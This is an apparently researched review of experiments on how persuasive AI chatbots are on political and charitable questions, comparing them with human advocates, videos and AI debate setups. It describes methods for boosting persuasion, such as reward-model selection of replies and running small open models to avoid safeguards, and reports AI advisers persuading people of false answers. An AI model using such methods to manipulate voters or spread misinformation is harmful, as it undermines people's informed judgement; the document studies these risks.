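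Large commercial models differ from small ones in more than size, which makes them hard to compare. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pre-training) and usually express its scale as the amount of computation this takes. They then train it further to behave in a particular way (post-training), and companies rarely disclose how. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore took open models, which anyone can modify, of very different sizes and gave them all the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a rise of 1.8 percentage points in persuasive effect. Across all the models, including commercial ones, the rise was 1.6 percentage points.

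Among the commercial models, size was a poor predictor of persuasive effect. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 are thought to be much larger than GPT-4o, yet a March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 pp, against 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the later one, had an effect of 8.6 pp. In a direct test, the two versions differed by 3.5 pp, more than the 3.2 pp the fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI's post-training is the obvious explanation, although nobody outside the company can say which part of it made the difference.

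Two further methods trained models specifically to persuade. Supervised fine-tuning trained the open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, and it made no measurable difference. Reward modelling worked better, and has three steps:

1. Collect conversations in which the participant's change of opinion is known. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283.
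2. Train a second model, the reward model, to predict from the conversation so far how much a given reply will change the person's mind.
3. At each turn, have the chatbot draft at least 12 replies, and send only the one with the highest predicted effect.

The chatbot itself learns nothing new in this procedure, because all the improvement comes from selection. A rough formula shows what it depends on. If the drafts differ in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of *s*, and the reward model's predictions correlate with their real persuasiveness at *r*, the best-looking of 12 drafts beats the average draft by about

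1.63 × *r* × *s*,

where 1.63 is how far the highest of 12 random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, in standard deviations. With *r* = 0.5 and *s* = 2 pp (both invented), selection gains 1.6 pp. If the drafts are nearly alike and *s* is 0.5 pp, it gains 0.4. This may be why reward modelling added 2.3 pp to the open models but only 0.6 to the commercial ones, since Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that commercial post-training makes a model's replies more alike. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from about 6 to 9 pp, as Hackenburg and colleagues report in the preprint, which put it level with the older GPT-4o or slightly ahead. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so a group without access to the largest systems, or one that wants to avoid their safeguards, could still build a capable persuader.

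The researchers also gave each chatbot one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random. The basic version told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others asked for storytelling, moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own moral values), or deep canvassing, a technique human campaigners use that relies on listening and exchanging personal experience. The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for the basic version. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic version. Both might work better for a human, because people may find a human's sympathy easier to believe.

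| What changed | Effect before the change | Change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 GPT-4o to March 2025 GPT-4o | 8.6 pp | +3.5 pp |
| Reward model added to open models | 7.3 pp | +2.3 pp |
| Basic instruction to information instruction | 8.3 pp | +2.3 pp |
| Ten times the computation, all models | 10.6 pp | +1.6 pp (predicted) |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 9.8 pp | +0.6 pp |
| Personal data about the participant | 8.5 pp | +0.4 pp |
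| Open models fine-tuned on successful conversations | 7.3 pp | +0.3 pp (could be chance) |

Personal data added surprisingly little persuasive effect, given public concern about campaigns using it to target individuals. Hackenburg and colleagues put participants' starting attitudes and reasons into the instructions, fine-tuned models on data that also included details such as age, gender and party, and trained a reward model on the same details. The average gain was 0.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 0.6), and no method gained more than 1 point in any experiment. In Poland, Lin and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot without personalisation, and the gap between the two candidates' chatbots was 1.6 points smaller (confidence interval from 6.0 smaller to 2.9 larger). This estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence, but it gives no sign of a large effect.

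These comparisons measure how much knowing someone's age, party and stated reasons adds to a chatbot's persuasiveness. They don't show that adapting to the listener is useless, since a chatbot with no personal data still reads what the person types and answers it. The value of more intimate information, such as months of private messages, remains unknown.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what a campaign could achieve by combining the best model, training, instructions and personal data. To avoid exaggerating the effect by selecting combinations that had done well by luck, they identified the most persuasive combinations in one part of the data and measured their effect in another. The estimated effect was 15.9 percentage points on average and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed, whose opinions had more room to shift.

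### Does the number of claims explain it?

The success of the information instruction led Hackenburg and colleagues to count claims. They used GPT-4o to find the fact-checkable statements in more than 91,000 conversations, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Claim density, the number of such statements in a conversation, was highest under the information instruction. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with that instruction and fewer than 10 with the others. Across the eight instructions, claim density and persuasive effect correlated at 0.77, and each extra claim went with an extra 0.3 pp. (The conditions that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.)

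Because the researchers assigned instructions at random, they can conclude that the information instruction increased both the number of claims and the amount of persuasion, but not that the additional claims caused the additional persuasion. The same instruction could also have made replies longer, more confident or more relevant to the question, and any of these changes might have increased persuasion instead. The correlation is also based on only eight instructions, and its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99.

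The combination designed for maximum persuasion made 22.5 claims per conversation, against an average of 5.6. At the slope of 0.3 pp per claim, those 16.9 extra claims would account for 5.1 pp of the 6.5 pp by which it beat the average condition. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models, which would account for about 0.35 pp, yet it raised their effect by 2.3 pp. Unless each of those claims was unusually persuasive, the reward model must have selected for something else as well, perhaps better-chosen claims. In a further analysis of all the randomised conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that claim density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effects, rising to 75% among commercial models.

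Lin and colleagues tested the idea more directly by telling some chatbots not to use facts, evidence or reasoned argument. The gap between the rival chatbots fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Because the researchers randomised the instruction, they could conclude that removing that whole kind of argument caused the fall. But the instruction removed reasons along with facts, and a chatbot that refuses to give any reason may put people off. Nawrocki's own supporters moved 3.3 points away from him after talking with the fact-free chatbot that argued for him, although part of that could be the usual drift of extreme first answers towards the middle.

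A cleaner experiment would hold the length, tone and main argument of each conversation constant and vary only the number of supporting claims. If persuasion rose with that number, the claims would be the cause. Until someone runs this experiment, the best reading is that substantive argument matters a good deal to a chatbot's success, and that the number of claims is an imperfect measure of substantive argument.

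### Does it matter that the chatbot can reply?

Early research on AI persuasion mostly used single written messages, and some of it asked people how persuasive they found a message rather than whether it changed their minds. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that participants rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology. For each standard deviation of ideological match, participants would give about $2 more out of $100 to a politician who used the messages. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* explains that such ratings are weak evidence because a message can win more approval without shifting anyone's attitude. That study measured support for the policies themselves. After showing that written messages could move opinion, researchers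 asked whether a conversation moved it further.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with a chatbot moved political attitudes more than a 200-word message written by the same model, which some participants read instead. GPT-4o's message moved attitudes by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved attitudes by 6.9 points, and a conversation with it moved them 3.6 points more. For both models, conversation was about one and a half times as persuasive as the message.

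Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no such advantage. In May 2024 they ran two experiments in the US, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on what schools should teach with 1,819. In each, GPT-4 argued against the participant's existing view in one of four ways:

- a generic message;
- a message tailored to the person's background and opinions;
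- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case directly;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique borrowed from therapy, in which it asked questions to help people talk themselves round and offered no new arguments.

The control groups read or chatted about board games. Argyle and colleagues had predicted that the four methods would rank in that order, with the generic message weakest. Instead, attitudes moved by about 2.5 to 4 pp almost regardless of method, and the motivational interview tended to do worst, with no clear effect on immigration. The tailored message did no better than the generic one. This is consistent with the 0.4 pp gain that Hackenburg and colleagues later measured, because an experiment of this size could not have detected so small a difference.

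The disagreement over conversation is harder to explain, and limited precision accounts for some of it. If conversation multiplies the effect of a message by one and a half, a 3 pp effect would rise to 4.5 pp, and Argyle and colleagues say that their design may miss differences of 1 to 1.5 pp. But their direct conversations did not tend to persuade more than single messages, and in some comparisons they persuaded less.

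The content of the conversations probably explains more. Argyle and colleagues tried to keep the argument the same so they could isolate the effect of thinking harder about it. GPT-4o's one-sentence summaries of the exchanges overlapped heavily across all four methods. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't try to hold the argument constant, and their chatbots could use every turn to bring up new evidence. Both results make sense if people change their minds because of the information they receive. A conversation would then help when it delivered more information than a short message, and the back-and-forth itself would add little. This account also fits the weak effect of the motivational interview. But nobody has confirmed it by counting the claims in Argyle and colleagues' conversations, and one-sentence summaries could hide large differences in supporting detail.

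The number of turns cannot be the reason, because it was six in one study and seven on average in the other. Time might be the reason, since the British conversations took nine minutes on average, while Argyle and colleagues' treatments lasted from a few seconds to a few minutes. GPT-4 was also an older model than GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, and extra turns might add little persuasion when the model is weaker.

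The studies also used different issues and attitude questions. Argyle and colleagues asked three broad questions each about immigration and schools, which are among the most divisive subjects in American politics. One question, for example, was how much to spend on border security. Hackenburg and colleagues covered 707 issues and measured agreement with the position the chatbot had argued for. Fixed opinions and broad questions would make every method look weaker, as every method did in the study by Argyle and colleagues, and would also shrink the differences between methods. To separate these explanations, a researcher could give one group a conversation and another group a written message with the same claims, using the same model and issues for both.

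### No human persuader and no reply

None of these experiments included a human persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that AI could outdo even elite human persuaders, because information seemed to be what worked and AI can produce large amounts of it almost instantly. They tested this prediction in their 2026 experiments.

No participant heard from the other side either. Lin and colleagues came closest, since they had a chatbot for each candidate in every election they studied, but each voter talked with only one. If the two Canadian effects simply added up, which the experiment didn't test, a voter who talked with both chatbots would end up 0.6 points closer to Poilievre (5.2 minus 4.6).

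## Does AI persuade more than human advocates?

In text conversations between strangers, AI persuades more than human advocates do, by a margin too large to attribute to chance. The best evidence comes from four preregistered experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. Three measured attitudes to ten UK policy proposals, and the last measured donations to charity.

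The project used six commercial models as AI persuaders, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the policy experiments, the researchers told every model to focus on facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in 2025. They recruited four kinds of human opponents.

| Human persuaders | Number | Who they were | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Ordinary members of the Prolific panel | 8.2 pp |
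| Tournament winners | 87 | Laypeople who came through a four-round persuasion contest | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | World-championship debaters who chose the issues and researched them | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 pp |

The offer of £1,000 cash bonuses gave the experts good reason to try to be persuasive. The debaters also held about five practice conversations each, though nobody told them how persuasive they had been. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare.

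The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 pp compared with a neutral chat, but AI shifted them by nearly twice as much. The order of the expert groups in the table means little, because the interval around AI's lead over the canvassers (4.3 to 7.5 pp) includes its leads over the debaters and the tournament winners. AI's lead over the debaters also depends on which AI conversations they are compared with. It was 6.0 pp when the comparison used only those from the debaters' own experiment.

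Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual human persuader who beat the AI. If the standard deviation of skill among debaters is only 0.7 percentage points, as it was among human persuaders generally, a debater would have to be more than six standard deviations above the debaters' average to match the AI. Perhaps people have little chance to show their talent in a chat window. The study did not include people with other persuasive skills, such as experienced politicians or salespeople.

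The humans' choice of style also doesn't explain why they were less persuasive than AI. In 71% of human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or attentive questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and were 6.0 percentage points less persuasive than conversations with AI.

### Raising money

Participants give up nothing by changing a rating, so in the fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave each one a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Each participant first talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers, or with an AI about a neutral topic. The canvassers came from Appco UK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

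The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p (95% confidence interval 1.5p to 11.6p), and the AI increased it by 21.3p (16.6p to 26.0p). After conversations with the AI, the share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher, and donors gave 12.9p more on average.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, which matches the central estimates (21.3/6.6 = 3.2). But the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect is so uncertain. If that effect were 11.6p and the AI's lead stayed at 14.7p, the ratio would be 2.3, and if it were 1.5p, the ratio would be almost 11. The estimate of the AI's lead is much more precise, with an interval of 11.3p to 18.1p.

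The task suited the AI in some ways. The researchers told it to explain what a donation achieves in practice, which earlier research had found effective, and the canvassers had to type. It is also much easier to give away a £1 windfall than to make a monthly payment from one's own account. Still, the canvassing firm knew this cause well, and the AI's lead was larger relative to the human effect than it had been for attitudes.

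### Slowing the AI down

At full speed the AI wrote 294 words per message and began its reply in under a second. The elite debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether these differences explained the AI's lead by running a version held to roughly human length and speed, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds.

The delay was easy to impose, since software can simply hold a message back. Length was harder, because models follow word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore changed the requested length each day according to what the model had written so far:

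ℓₜ = (Ē − pₜM̄ₜ) / (1 − pₜ)

Here Ē is the debaters' average length, M̄ₜ is the model's average up to day *t*, pₜ is the share of planned conversations already completed, and ℓₜ is the new requested length. If a model has averaged 61 words over the first 40% of its conversations, it needs to average (51 − 0.4 × 61)/0.6 ≈ 44 words over the remaining 60% to finish with an average of 51.

Some of the elite debaters also returned for this experiment and had access to a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments.

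| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Shortfall against full-speed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters, before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 pp |
| Elite debaters, after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 pp |
| AI held to human pace | 55 | 92 | 4.2 pp |
| AI at full speed | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

The slowed AI and the coached debaters tied. With about 1,100 conversations for the debaters, 1,400 for the slowed AI, and an assumed standard deviation of 15 points after adjustment, the margin of error on the difference is about ±1.2 percentage points, and somewhat larger after accounting for variation between persuaders. This rules out a lead like the one the AI had at full speed, but not a one-point lead for either side. The debaters were further behind before coaching, so the slowed AI might have beaten them by a point or two then, but that comparison uses results from two separate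 experiments.

Because the researchers randomly assigned people to the slow or the fast AI, they can conclude that the restrictions caused the 4.2 pp drop. They can't tell which restriction was responsible, because messages became shorter, waits became longer, and the number of fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, all at once. A wait of a minute and a half might bore people or give them time to think of objections. Short messages might look less authoritative whatever they contain.

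Hackenburg and colleagues think the claims matter most. People who talked with the slowed AI rated its arguments 11.8 points weaker and said they had learned 11.8 points less, while their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. False claims seem to have contributed about as much to persuasion as true ones. After adjustment for claims, humans were only 0.9 pp less persuasive than the full-speed AI, with an interval from 3.0 pp less to 1.1 pp more.

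That is good circumstantial evidence, but as in the 2025 experiments, researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims. A curious participant may stay longer, hear more claims and also be easier to persuade. To separate the effect of length from that of speed, researchers would also need to test a fast AI that writes short messages and a slow AI that writes long ones.

### Is a slower AI a fairer opponent?

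Campaigns have no reason to slow their chatbots, since speed is most of what they are paying for. The full-speed result, rather than the result of a slowed test, therefore predicts what campaign chatbots will do.

The slow version is the better test of whether AI makes a stronger case with the same number of words, and there the AI had no measurable advantage over coached debaters. A lead of 5 to 8 points could come entirely from saying more, so it shouldn't be taken as evidence of superhuman rhetoric or special insight into what moves people.

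The experiment also slowed people down. Human persuaders could not copy and paste, which kept out AI-generated text, and they could not start typing until their partner had replied. These were sensible precautions, but a real campaign worker might have prepared answers ready to send. Letting debaters use a file of such answers would make the contest more even without slowing the AI.

Speech would change the numbers further. A debater who types 54 words in 95 seconds is typing about 34 words a minute. At an ordinary speaking rate of around 150 words a minute, the same person would say nearly 240 words in that time, close to the AI's 294. If people are persuaded by the quantity of information, much of the AI's lead over human advocates may be due to how slowly people type, and it could shrink in phone or doorstep conversations. A talking AI would also lose some of its speed, since people can't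 listen as fast as they can read.

### Chatbots against campaign videos

Campaigns do much of their persuading through advertising. Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with short campaign-style videos in two experiments, conducted in August and November 2025 with 19,145 people. They measured the share of people who supported a policy, so the effects below are in percentage points rather than points on an attitude scale.

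A video of a human advocate increased support by 13.5 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college tuition. The four chatbots tested in August increased support by an average of 20.3 points, 6.8 points more than the video.

The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault made the video appear as a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead used a result from an earlier study, in which a video against raising the minimum wage had an effect of 9.7 pp. Reweighting that study's participants to resemble the new ones lowered the estimate to 5.9 pp. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 pp, which is 7.7 pp larger than the reweighted estimate and 3.9 pp larger than the original. The November experiment tested newer models but included no human persuader.

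Even the immigration result compares a short video with a much longer chat. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, enough for perhaps 75 to 150 spoken words. The typical chat had seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote 614 words and the participant wrote 68. The chatbot group received at least four times as many words, could ask questions, and had to take an active part. Any of these differences might explain the chatbot's lead, even if AI is no better at making a case. A fairer comparison would have a human type in the same chat window, or have an AI-written script read out in the same video. The result is more useful to a campaign choosing between a video and a chatbot, though the campaign would also need to consider how many voters would finish a seven-turn chat without being paid.

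Chen and colleagues also reused the 2025 instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence. On average, it made the model no more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, which is puzzling if information explains AI's success.

| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp |
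| GPT-5 | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp |

The instruction that reduced GPT-5's effect had also reduced GPT-4.1's in August, from 17.1 to 12.7 pp. Chen and colleagues used another model to rate the conversations and found that opinions changed more when the chatbot urged people to do something, such as sign a petition, but not when it relied more heavily on sources and numbers. GPT-5 urged people to act a great deal when told only to persuade. It is uncertain whether the urging caused the larger changes, because a chatbot may suggest a petition only once someone has begun to change their mind. The rating for explicit sources and numbers also doesn't measure how many claims a chatbot makes, since it could make thirty without citing anything.

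The two sets of results can both be right if the instruction makes some models informative and others dry. Hackenburg and colleagues gave that instruction to every model in their policy experiments, including GPT-5.4. If it made GPT-5.4 less persuasive, as it did its predecessors, their experiments understated how persuasive the model could be.

### When AI writes less, or works from the same arguments

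If AI is more persuasive because it says more, its advantage should shrink when it has to be brief or when the human advocate has the same material. Two smaller experiments are consistent with this prediction, though neither was designed to test it.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms for ten minutes each. Each person argued a randomly assigned side against GPT-4 or another participant, and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and the human opponents wrote more.

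Under those conditions, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than human debaters. The odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 21.9% higher against GPT-4 than against a human, but the interval runs from 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher. GPT-4 beat the human baseline only when it also received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics, with odds 81.2% higher (26.0% to 160.7%). Human debaters were not measurably more persuasive when they received the same details.

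Salvi and colleagues also express the 81.2% increase in odds as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time, since 1.812/(1 + 1.812) = 0.644. That percentage excludes ties. If 60% of comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in about 26% of all comparisons and the human in about 14%.

The experiment does not establish that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. The original paper reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the data than without, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, traced that result to a calculation error. The corrected *p*-value is 0.07. The setting was also unusual because the people targeted for persuasion were themselves arguing the opposite case. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, their opinions tended to move away from their opponent's position.

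*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human persuaders, who earned a $1 bonus if they moved their partner towards the middle of a seven-point scale on whether the US should admit fewer immigrants. GPT-4o had the same task and the same list of arguments, and another group only read the list. The groups, of about 280 people each, did not differ significantly in how far from the middle they ended up.

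A sample that size can reliably detect only a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the study could have missed a smaller one. Walter also had no untreated group and excluded everyone who began at the midpoint. Some of the movement towards the middle may therefore have happened without the conversations, since people who give extreme first answers tend to give more moderate ones later. That tendency should affect all the groups alike, so it shouldn't bias the comparison between them. The change in the human group was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The AI conversations contained more arguments than the human ones (a median of five against three), yet people who heard more arguments from the AI moved less. The extra arguments may have put them off, or the AI may have kept arguing with people who were unwilling to change their minds.

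*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that AI was more persuasive than paid humans, but the task was a quiz. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, while a persuader tried to steer them towards the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 59.9% of the time when it was a human.

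Someone who ignored the persuader would agree with it about half the time, since it argued for the right answer on about half the questions and for the wrong one on the rest. By that standard Claude's influence was about 17.5 points and the humans' about 10. Claude also wrote about five times as many words. Quantity can't be the whole story, however, because another model, DeepSeek v3, wrote more than three times as many words as the humans and had no significant overall lead. (Its human comparison group came from the earlier experiment.)

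Claude's lead also started at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly one point per question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had confidently resisted one of these attempts, they followed Claude less often on later questions, but they did not become less likely to follow human persuaders in the same way. Voters can rarely tell that a political claim is false as easily as people can spot an obviously wrong quiz answer, so a chatbot that spreads political misinformation may not lose credibility as quickly.

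Liu and colleagues suspect that extreme words such as "completely" and "totally", which Claude used more often than the humans did, made it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues checked this in their own data, but their AI used fewer such words than human persuaders, and adjusting for these words did not reduce its lead.

### Winning a debate and changing minds

Another way to compare AI with human advocates is to ask judges who won a debate. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) put Meta's Llama 3.1 405B into 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the speakers were. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score.

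A win rate and a change in attitude measure different things, so this apparent parity with experts need not conflict with the 4.6 pp lead over elite debaters. In the road-charge town, the AI advocate moved people by 10 points and the human by 7, but judges who compared the transcripts might still prefer the human for wit or neater structure. A win rate near 50% also doesn't show whether the two debaters are superb or hopeless, because every win for one side is a loss for the other.

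Raters generally scored the model higher than humans on performance (clarity, confidence and formality) but about the same on substance (convincingness, evidence and originality). Their own opinions tended to move towards whichever side they named as the winner, whether human or AI. They may have been persuaded because a speaker won, or they may have named a speaker the winner because that speaker persuaded them. The older model and the head-to-head format are further reasons not to read 51.2% as an estimate of how far AI moves opinion.

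### Outside the chat window

Hackenburg and colleagues' result is strong for the situation they tested, but that situation differs from ordinary political talk. The persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and a message from a trusted friend may be much harder for an AI to beat. Face-to-face talk also adds voice, expression and standing, although the researchers cite recent work in which video made political messages only slightly more persuasive and attentive listening made video conversations no more persuasive. Those findings make it less likely that warmth alone would bring human advocates level with AI, but they don't settle whether faster speech would.

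Participants were also paid to take part and spent a median of 14 minutes discussing policy. AI was still more persuasive than human advocates in participants' first session and in 45 of 49 subgroups, so its advantage does not seem to depend on experienced survey-takers or on one kind of person. But every subgroup consisted of people who had agreed to take part. Someone who would stop reading after the first long paragraph would miss the information that makes AI persuasive, and might give a hesitant human volunteer more time.

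Telling people whether they are talking to a human or an AI might also change the result, though the evidence so far shows little sign that disclosing AI makes it much less persuasive. Research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, people recognised GPT-4 about three-quarters of the time, and those who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position than those who thought it was human, perhaps because conceding to a machine is less embarrassing. Neither finding covers a chatbot that says it was made by a party the voter dislikes.

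## What happens when the other side can answer?

AI was more persuasive than human advocates in conversations with no opposing advocate. Political scientists used human messages to study the effect of adding an opponent long before anyone tested it with chatbots.

### When opposing messages cancel

Much of that work concerns framing, or presenting an issue so that one consideration comes to mind ahead of others. For example, a question about whether a city should let a hate group hold a rally can stress free speech or the risk of violence. Early experiments usually gave each person one frame and often found large shifts, which made public opinion look easy to change.

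Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, objected that people in a real dispute usually hear more than one frame. They asked people about a rally of this kind and about government spending on the poor, giving some one frame, some the opposing frame and some both. A single frame moved opinion towards the side it favoured. People who heard both tended to take the side that fitted their existing values.

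Opposing frames don't always cancel out, though. For *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman had a separate group rate the strength of various arguments, then varied which arguments people read and how often. Two strong opposing arguments left opinion roughly where it would have been without either. A strong argument had more influence than a weak one even when people read the weak one repeatedly, and a weak argument sometimes pushed people away from its own side when they also read a strong opposing one. In later experiments, they presented the two sides at different times, and many people gave more weight to the later message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who form a judgement as they go were more likely to stick with what they heard first.

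A simple averaging rule reproduces most of this. Suppose a resident of the road-charge town starts at 50, with a weight of 3 on that starting view. An argument for the charge pulls towards 90 with weight *w₁*, and an argument against it pulls towards 10 with weight *w₂*:

support = (3 × 50 + *w₁* × 90 + *w₂* × 10) / (3 + *w₁* + *w₂*)

| What the resident hears | *w₁* | *w₂* | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
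| Only the argument for | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| Two equally strong arguments | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| A weaker argument against | 1 | 0.5 | 54.4 |
| The argument against, after the first has half faded | 0.5 | 1 | 45.6 |
| A reply that also discredits the first argument | 0 | 1 | 40 |

The weights are invented, but the last row shows why a reply can do more than a second message. If the opponent proves that the traffic figures were made up, the advocate loses the original gain and the opponent's argument still counts. Framing experiments mostly leave this out because their messages don't respond to each other.

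### A weekend of organised debate

Deliberative polls come closer to open debate. Researchers survey a broadly representative group of citizens, bring them together to discuss the issues with balanced information, and survey them again. In September 2019, 523 Americans travelled to Dallas for one called America in One Room. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes how participants read balanced briefings that bipartisan experts had vetted, and discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in small groups with a moderator. They also questioned panels of policy experts who disagreed with one another.

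In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues compared the participants with a control group that answered the same questions before and after. Democrats and Republicans began sharply divided on 26 of the 49 proposals. By the end of the weekend they had moved closer on 22 of those 26, 19 of them by a statistically significant amount. Hostility towards the other party also fell a good deal.

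These results show that hearing both sides can change opinions substantially, although average support for each proposal could hide much of the change.

But the experiment can't show how much of the change came from opposing arguments. Participants also received vetted information, had a moderator to keep order, and spent a weekend with people they would rarely have met otherwise. They had agreed to travel to Dallas to talk about politics, too. America in One Room is better evidence of what debate can do under good conditions than of what it does on an ordinary evening online. (How long the changes lasted is a separate matter. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) describes people eventually going back to their old views.)

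### Two AI debaters against one AI adviser

Some of the best evidence on how replies affect AI persuasion comes from research on how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do. One proposal is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare this with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time.

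*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with advice from a single adviser, using questions about short stories that the judges hadn't read. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% with a human adviser. The adviser could write twice as much per turn as each debater, so the maximum amount of argument per round was the same. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges' accuracy didn't differ detectably between the two formats. More than half the errors with a human adviser came from the adviser obscuring the evidence, and GPT-4 may not yet have been good enough at that for an opponent to matter.

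Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, moved the test to a subject people already disagreed about. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true or false. In half of the 896 sessions, participants questioned two copies of GPT-4o that argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In the other half, they questioned one copy, which argued for a randomly chosen answer.

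| Judges and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, two debaters | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream, one adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical, two debaters | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical, one adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Two debaters helped both mainstream judges and sceptics by about 7 percentage points. The single adviser left mainstream judges worse off and seems to have helped sceptics a little. The final gap between the formats was 15.2 points for mainstream judges but only 4.7 for sceptics, and the smaller gap could be chance. Sceptics in the adviser sessions also started lower, so they gained only about 2 points less than sceptics who heard two debaters.

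For political persuasion, the number of people who changed their answer matters more than the number who were right. When the single adviser argued against a person's first answer, only that person could argue back. In the debates, one debater always attacked the first answer and the other always defended it. The switching rates below are calculated from Rahman and colleagues' counts.

| Person's first answer | Switched after one adviser opposed it | Switched after a debate |
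|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 75% | 45% |
| Right | 51% | 15% |

Adding a defender cut switches from right to wrong answers by about 70%, but cut switches from wrong to right by only 40%. A 2024 model arguing for a wrong answer talked people out of the correct one about half the time when it was unopposed, and less than a sixth of the time when a defender was present.

This is the clearest sign so far that a reply weakens AI persuasion, and that it weakens false persuasion most. But the evidence is limited because all the sessions came from 68 people and the claims were narrower than the beliefs that defined the two groups. One was about whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, and a mask sceptic and a mask enthusiast could both accept that they do. The sceptics started out almost as accurate as everyone else, so the claims may not have challenged their convictions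 much.

Rahman and colleagues also measured judges' confidence using the Brier score, the average squared gap between how sure people were and whether they were right, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after talking to one adviser. Someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25, which is better than judges did after talking to one adviser.

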